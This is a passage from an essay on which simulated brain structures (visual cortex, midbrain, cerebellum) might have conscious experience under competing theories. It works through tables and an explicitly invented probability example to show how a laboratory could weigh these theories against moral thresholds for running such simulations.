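
Other critics name specific things that software lacks. Anil Seth suspects that experience depends on being alive, because the brain's most basic predictions concern keeping the body within the limits it needs to survive. A computer doesn't have to keep itself alive from one moment to the next. Peter Godfrey-Smith stresses the large-scale electrical rhythms of living brains, in which cells affect one another not only by sending spikes through synapses. Damasio and Singer propose a role for slow fibres and chemicals that spread between cells. Current simulations include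 little or none of this. Zanichelli and colleagues list gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) among the details whose importance nobody yet knows.

Any of these objections could be right, but they don't let a laboratory be confident that its simulation has no experience. Many defenders of the workspace, recurrent processing and higher-order theories accept functionalism. One exception is Ned Block, who favours recurrent processing but treats it as a biological theory. A laboratory that takes the functionalist versions seriously can't rule out experience in every simulation just because it is software. The Fugaku model's slow speed does little to rule out experience either. If the right process is enough for experience, an experience that lasts a second in a mouse might take half a minute in the machine.

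### How much cortex is too much?

The verdicts below assume that the model receives a background drive and has no higher-order thalamus, midbrain or body. Except in the last row, they also assume that software can have experience.

| Account | Primary visual cortex alone | Several visual areas with feedback | Whole posterior cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Unlikely | A real chance | A real chance |
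| Other hot-zone accounts | Very unlikely | Possible | A real chance |
| Workspace and higher-order theories | No | No | Very unlikely |
| Thalamocortical accounts | No | No | No, unless something replaces the loop |
| Midbrain account | No | No | No |
| Integrated information theory | Almost none on an ordinary computer; possible on brain-like hardware | The same | The same, but with more at stake |

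The primary visual cortex alone is the hardest case to judge. Lamme's theory counts sideways signals within an area as well as feedback from later areas, and Ito's model has many sideways connections. The modellers arranged them so that an excitatory cell gets more of its input from cells whose positions line up with the angle it responds to most strongly. Connections like these could help join short lines into longer contours, and Lamme associates this kind of grouping with seeing.

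The best evidence against experience in this model comes from the patients, described earlier, who have an intact primary visual cortex but damage to the areas just beyond it. They report being blind in a quarter of the visual field, although the matching part of their primary visual cortex presumably still has its sideways connections, and they also have a thalamus and brainstem. This evidence depends on reports, so it can't rule out some experience that the patients have no way to describe, but it is a good reason to think that the primary visual cortex can't produce experience without other areas. A model of the primary visual cortex alone therefore meets the standard for being confidently without experience, though more narrowly than the predictive model did. The test with Lamme's textured squares would be worth running on this model too. If the model treated the square differently from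 its background without any feedback from later areas, this conclusion would be much less secure.

The answer changes when a modeller adds later visual areas and lets them send signals back. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) describes a model of 32 areas of the macaque's vision-related cortex. The model represents each area by the tissue beneath one square millimetre of surface, and its pattern of connections between areas comes from anatomical tracing studies. In one of its states, the areas fire irregularly and interact strongly. Such a model has feedback between areas, sideways signals and waking-like activity, and it is hard to say what else Lamme's theory would require. Lamme could add that the network must also organise its visual input, but a modeller would want it to do that anyway. A model of several visual areas with feedback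 therefore can't confidently be called free of experience, even though most theories on the list still imply that it feels nothing.

We can be even less confident that a simulation of the whole posterior cortex would lack experience. It would contain everything that Koch and Boly think supplies the contents of experience, and they regard most of what is missing as background that a drive might replace. It would also contain some of the parietal neurons that Dehaene includes in the workspace, though it probably couldn't broadcast anything in the way he describes without their prefrontal partners. The Fugaku simulation has a frontal cortex too, so workspace theorists can't rule out experience in it on the grounds that one is missing. Its branching neurons could also have the separate top and base that dendritic integration theory requires. If they do, the missing thalamus would be that theory's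 main reason for doubting that the simulation has experience.

On Lamme's theory, the number of neurons matters much less than these connections, so a few thousand neurons with the right feedback might give more reason to suspect experience than billions with the wrong kind. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. It ran at 1/120 of natural speed, and the modellers had to guess much of the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells.

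The midbrain account implies that the simulation has no experience, but this may also change as models develop. Schons calls for a faithful emulation to include a virtual body and interacting neuromodulatory systems with feedback. No simulated rodent brain controls a body yet, but adding both would replace the fixed drive with something that responds to the animal's needs.

### Would the experience feel good or bad?

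If a model of the visual areas did have experiences, they would probably feel neither good nor bad. When surgeons stimulate a patient's visual cortex, the patient typically reports flashes, colours or shapes, not delight or distress. Seizures that begin there often start with coloured spots or lights. Very bright light can hurt, but the pain seems to depend on pathways from the eye and face, which the model leaves out. The model also lacks the structures that researchers most often connect with good and bad feelings, such as the orbitofrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate, the hypothalamus and the periaqueductal grey.

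It is harder to be confident about a simulation of the whole posterior cortex, because it would include areas for touch and the body. Stimulating the cortex rarely causes pain, but most of the exceptions come from the back of the insula and the neighbouring part of the parietal lobe, and that part of the parietal lobe would be in the model. Midbrain theorists would say that activity there can't hurt without the structures beneath the cortex. A cortical theorist who thinks those structures only pass the signal along would have to accept that the simulation might be in pain.

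## Which structures a brain model could leave out

Leaving the brainstem out of a model would persuade a midbrain theorist that it has no experience, but not most cortical theorists. Leaving out the cortex would do roughly the opposite. Because no single structure is essential to experience on every account, a laboratory that wants to persuade all these theorists would have to consider each account when choosing what to leave out, then decide how much remaining doubt it can accept.

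### The accounts side by side

The table sorts the main structures by their role in each account. Frontal accounts are the workspace and higher-order theories, and posterior accounts include the hot zone view and Victor Lamme's theory. A structure is "unnecessary" if a brain could have some experience without it, even if that experience would be poorer.

| Structure | Cases that bear on it most directly | Frontal | Posterior | Thalamocortical | Midbrain |
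|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal cortex | The child with almost no frontal lobes | Constitutive | Unnecessary | Constitutive | Unnecessary |
| Posterior cortex | Patients who lose colour or motion; isolated hemispheres | Constitutive | Constitutive | Constitutive | Unnecessary |
| Higher-order thalamus | Anaesthetised monkeys roused by a current; rats without a thalamus | Enabling | Enabling | Constitutive | Unnecessary |
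| Midbrain and hypothalamus | Children without a cortex; blindsight | Enabling | Enabling | Enabling | Constitutive |
| Arousal system in the pons | Strokes that cause coma | Enabling | Enabling | Enabling | Enabling for Merker, constitutive for Solms |
| Cerebellum | People born without one | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |

Some of these entries are simplifications. Thalamocortical accounts require some cortex but no particular part of it, so a model could leave out either the front or the back of the cortex and still have a working loop. Some higher-order theorists would say the posterior cortex only supplies the signal that the frontal lobes make conscious.

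Modellers are most likely to misjudge the enabling structures, because a model's background drive may already perform their function. Omitting a constitutive structure is a more reliable way to rule out experience, as long as the modeller doesn't rebuild its function elsewhere in the program. Omitting a structure that isn't necessary for experience makes no difference.

To count as without experience under a given account, a model must lack something that is constitutive of experience under that account. No structure in the table is constitutive under all four accounts, so omitting only one of the listed structures cannot rule out experience under all four.

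### What each account needs at minimum

Frontal theories set the strictest requirements for consciousness. In these theories, consciousness needs both a sensory signal and a system that broadcasts the signal across distant brain areas or judges whether it reflects something real. A model of the visual cortex would include the signal but no such system.

According to posterior theories, experience requires much less of the brain. On Lamme's theory, a few sensory areas may be enough if they exchange signals in both directions and are as active as they would be in a waking animal.

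In thalamocortical accounts, consciousness requires a patch of cortex, a higher-order thalamus and signals that travel both ways between them. In dendritic integration theory, it also requires cells that combine sensory input with context.

According to midbrain accounts, experience doesn't require any cortex. In Merker's version, it requires a mechanism that weighs needs, targets and actions together in one spatial frame. In Solms's version, it requires the periaqueductal grey and the arousal system, along with competing needs for them to rank.

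The visual cortex is hard to model without risking experience, because posterior theories treat it as constitutive of experience. Under these theories, leaving out the rest of the brain would not be enough to rule out experience. A laboratory would have to leave something out of the visual cortex itself, above all the feedback from later areas to earlier ones.

### Leaving out the cortex, the brainstem or both

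If a laboratory left out only the cortex, midbrain theorists would still think the model might feel something. Cortical theorists would mostly be satisfied that it felt nothing, but those in the R3 group allow that other tissue could do the cortex's job. Coppola points out that the brainstem is well placed to integrate information, broadcast it, take part in feedback loops and represent signals a second time. The leading cortical theories describe these same functions. Theorists who care about the function rather than the tissue should therefore check whether a detailed brainstem model performs it. Most would probably answer that the brainstem does too little of it, but their theories rarely specify how much is enough.

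If the laboratory leaves out only the brainstem, including the midbrain, it removes most of what midbrain theorists consider important, though a cautious modeller would leave out the hypothalamus too. The thalamus and cortex remain, so if the modeller replaces the brainstem's activating input, the model could still have experience according to thalamocortical, posterior and frontal accounts.

Leaving out both the cortex and the midbrain group satisfies every position from R1 to R5, provided nothing else in the model performs the functions of either. Birch thinks everyone should agree that a theory on which neither the neocortex nor the midbrain matters faces severe difficulties. The main exception is the idea that the thalamus is the sole site of experience. This idea has little support, but researchers who are worried about it can leave out the thalamus too. The remaining model could be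 used to study breathing or balance, but not vision.

No account requires the cerebellum, the eyes or the spinal cord for experience, and probably none requires the hippocampus. Coppola reports that people who lose large parts of the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, still seem to have experiences. The claustrum, a thin sheet of cells beneath the insula, seems unnecessary too, since a patient whose claustrum had been completely destroyed showed all the signs of experience. It was once considered a possible exception because strong stimulation of the fibres beside it disrupted another patient's voluntary behaviour and left a gap in that patient's memory.

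The hippocampus and cerebellum are the safest structures to model by themselves. For the same reason, leaving them out of a simulated cortex does not make it any less likely to have experiences.

### The cerebellum

Birch uses the cerebellum to show why a brain model's size is a poor guide to whether it might be conscious. The cerebellum has more than four times as many neurons as the cortex. It helps to predict what a movement will feel like and registers an error when the prediction is wrong. That kind of processing could have turned out to be essential for consciousness, but some people born without a cerebellum are conscious, which is good evidence that it isn't.

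Size is just as misleading in computer models. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) reports that Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a resting cerebellum on a human scale, with about 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion connections. The Fugaku simulation of the whole mouse cortex has almost ten million neurons (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). The cerebellum model has about 7,000 times as many neurons, yet the cortex model gives much more reason for concern about experience.

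Coppola agrees that experience doesn't strictly require a cerebellum but thinks researchers dismiss it too quickly. Magnetic pulses over the cerebellum affect how well people judge motion, recognise emotions and remember visual sequences. A meta-analysis of 44 studies found a medium-sized effect on the accuracy of perception. One 38-year-old patient had hallucinations and uncontrollable bursts of emotion after surgeons removed a tumour from his or her cerebellum. Coppola concludes that the cerebellum belongs to the full neural correlate of consciousness because it helps shape what people experience.

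The cases of people born without a cerebellum are also less clear-cut than theorists tend to suggest, and some of these people have pronounced difficulties. Coppola argues that a brain that never had a cerebellum can develop to work without one, while an adult who damages theirs loses something the rest of the brain has always worked with. He compares this with the child who grew up with almost no frontal lobes. If people born without a cerebellum show that experience doesn't need one, then by the same reasoning this child shows that experience doesn't need the frontal cortex. A frontal theorist can answer that other areas took over in that child, but other areas may also have taken over in people born without a cerebellum.

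Coppola's evidence doesn't make a cerebellum model much more worrying, because it comes from people with a working cortex and brainstem. A change in the cerebellum may alter their experience by changing the input to those structures, just as an eye injury does.

People born without a cerebellum show that the rest of the brain is enough for experience, but their cases also leave open whether a cerebellum would be enough by itself. A better reason to doubt this is that no well-supported theory implies it. Integrated information theorists add that the cerebellum consists largely of separate modules that hardly affect one another.

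### How much doubt to accept

Even if a brain model's omissions are carefully chosen, there is some chance that it has experience. Birch doesn't say how small that chance must be. He appeals to the old idea of "moral certainty", or enough confidence to set a possibility aside when the stakes are high. He admits that deciding when the evidence is strong enough is partly a value judgement. His standard excludes speculative theories first, so they can't make a system a candidate for having experience.

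Birch thinks it would be reckless or negligent to risk making a sentience candidate suffer without first asking what precautions would be proportionate. People can still disagree about what those precautions are.

People who disagree about which brain structures produce consciousness can agree on a standard of this kind. Scientific American reports that nearly 600 scientists signed the 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which describes consciousness in all vertebrates as at least "a realistic possibility". Mark Solms signed it, and so did Anil Seth, who leans towards the view that consciousness depends on the cortex.

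The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long instead set a threshold of a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious. They argue that people should give at least some moral consideration to any being at or above that threshold, because we already take small risks of serious harm into account, for instance when we condemn drunk driving. They chose the figure to be generous to sceptics, and their own threshold would be much lower. They say philosophers generally put the cut-off between one in ten thousand and one in ten quadrillion. Bradley and Saad also rely on a non-negligible probability of having moral interests, but they don't give a number.

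A numerical threshold lets in possibilities that Birch would screen out. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that every running program has a little experience. Even a spreadsheet then has ten times the probability needed to pass Sebo and Long's threshold. They could fairly reply that a program that passes is owed only some consideration, and that considering a spreadsheet takes very little time. But a laboratory that wants to use the threshold to tell risky models from safe ones will have to exclude some theories beforehand, much as Birch does.

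The third standard requires no probabilities. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a "principle of analogy" for virtual animals. It rests on the assumption that "any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*), so people should treat the emulation as they would treat the original. Sandberg argues that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, doing the same to an emulated mouse comes from the same cruelty (quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*).

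This is easy to apply to a complete copy of a mouse's brain. The copy gets whatever protection a mouse should get, and nobody has to decide first whether mice feel pain in the cortex or the midbrain.

### Applying Sandberg's principle to part of a brain

The principle is much harder to apply to a model of the visual cortex alone. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg's description of emulating a whole brain, in which researchers scan a particular brain and write software with essentially the same internal causal structure. Sandberg has also expressed concern about CyberChild, a simulated infant with only 21 neurons in each brain region, partly because it joined many regions into something like an organism.

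We could compare the model with the visual cortex as it works inside a mouse. But we normally say that the mouse sees, not that its cortex does, and the cortex may have no mental properties of its own. If it has none, the principle gives no reason to protect the model. By the same reasoning, a model of the midbrain would get no protection, even though Merker and Solms think the midbrain and nearby structures could support experience by themselves.

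We also can't assume that parts of brains never have mental properties. A person who lost one neuron would still be conscious, so the remaining neurons would be enough for experience. Those neurons were only part of a brain before the loss, and it would be odd if they gained the capacity for experience just because another neuron died. If a very large part of a brain can have that capacity, we still need to know how small a part can have it, and we can't work that out by analogy with the whole animal.

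Another option is to treat the model as if it were the entire mouse. This is cautious, but it would give a simulated retina or cerebellum the same protection as a mouse, so laboratories would have little reason to choose models that are less likely to have experiences.

The most sensible comparison for the model is a mouse's visual cortex, removed from the animal and kept active with the same input. Nobody knows whether that tissue would have experiences. The disconnected hemispheres in the Milan study are the nearest human example, but they produced slow waves, which a model driven by input need not do. What the principle implies for the model therefore still depends on which account is right.

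In an interview with Gizmodo, Sandberg spoke of an emulation having the same mental "processes" as the original. It is unclear whether that description could apply to an emulation of only part of a brain. The visual cortex carries out processes, but they might not be mental when nothing else is attached to it.

The predictive model fits Sandberg's description even less closely, because it reproduces neurons' responses but not the signals between them. The principle doesn't apply to it, and so gives no evidence about whether the model has experience.

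### An example with invented numbers

A laboratory can make its assumptions explicit by putting numbers on them. All the numbers below are invented, and someone with different views should replace them.

Suppose the laboratory gives frontal accounts a weight of 0.30, posterior accounts 0.25, thalamocortical accounts 0.20 and midbrain accounts 0.25. These weights are its degrees of confidence in each account, and they add up to 1. It also thinks there is a 0.5 chance that software can have experience at all. For each model, it then estimates the chance of experience if a given account is true and software can have experience. The overall chance is

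*P* = *s* × (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + *w*₄*p*₄)

where *s* is the chance that software can have experience, each *w* is the weight of an account, and each *p* is the model's chance of experience on that account.

For a driven simulation of several visual areas with feedback, the laboratory might put the chance at 0.30 on posterior accounts, 0.05 on thalamocortical accounts and zero on the others. The calculation is

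0.5 × (0.25 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.05) = 0.0425, or 4.25%.

The same method gives these results for four models:

| Model | Frontal | Posterior | Thalamocortical | Midbrain | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driven simulation of visual cortex | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 | 4.25% |
| Predictive model of visual cortex | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.25% |
| Midbrain model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 7.5% |
| Cerebellum model | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05% |

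The midbrain model is the most likely to have experience, even though three-quarters of the weight is on accounts that give it no chance of any. If the other weights are rescaled in proportion, the laboratory would have to give midbrain accounts a weight of less than about 0.003 to bring this model's probability of experience below one in a thousand. Very few people who know the evidence from children without a cortex could justify that much confidence that midbrain accounts are wrong.

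The posterior estimate contributes 3.75 of the driven simulation's 4.25 percentage points. But even if the laboratory reduced it to zero, the thalamocortical estimate would leave a 0.5 per cent chance of experience, five times Sebo and Long's threshold. If the other estimates stayed the same, the chance that software can have experience would have to fall from 50 per cent to below about 1.2 per cent to bring the simulation under the threshold.

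The predictive model is closer to the line. With the other inputs fixed, it falls below one in a thousand only if its posterior estimate is below 0.008, because

0.5 × 0.25 × 0.008 = 0.001.

It would also pass with the original estimate of 0.02 if the chance that software can have experience were below 0.2. But choosing 0.007 over 0.009 for the posterior estimate would be hard to defend. Evidence about the model could justify lowering that estimate, for example a finding that its core doesn't separate a textured square from its background.

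The standards differ most clearly on the predictive model. It can meet the bar of having no real chance of experience on any serious account, because the 0.02 reflects doubt about how to read Lamme's theory rather than a clear prediction of the theory. At 0.25 per cent, it still fails a threshold of one in a thousand, but that doesn't mean the laboratory must stop using it. Sebo and Long's standard would require some thought about the model's possible interests, and a short review might be enough at that probability.

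The weights given to the accounts don't affect the result for the cerebellum model, because its estimate is the same on every account. The model passes at a threshold of one in a thousand, but would reach that threshold if the laboratory doubled the estimate to 0.002. It fails at one in ten thousand. Nobody can estimate such small chances accurately, so whether a model passes a very low threshold depends mostly on how willing people are to give very small estimates.

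The calculation also treats every kind of experience alike. Sebo and Long use consciousness as a stand-in for moral standing, partly because they expect the step from having experiences to having good or bad ones to be the easier step. That may be wrong for a model that could see but has none of the structures most closely tied to feeling. If the laboratory thought that only one in 50 conscious models of this kind would have good or bad experiences, the chance that the driven simulation could suffer or enjoy anything would be 4.25% × 0.02, or 0.085 per cent, just under one in a thousand. The simulation would still fail a standard that rules out any experience. For a midbrain model, the chance would fall little or not at all, because on Solms's account any experience it had would consist of feelings.
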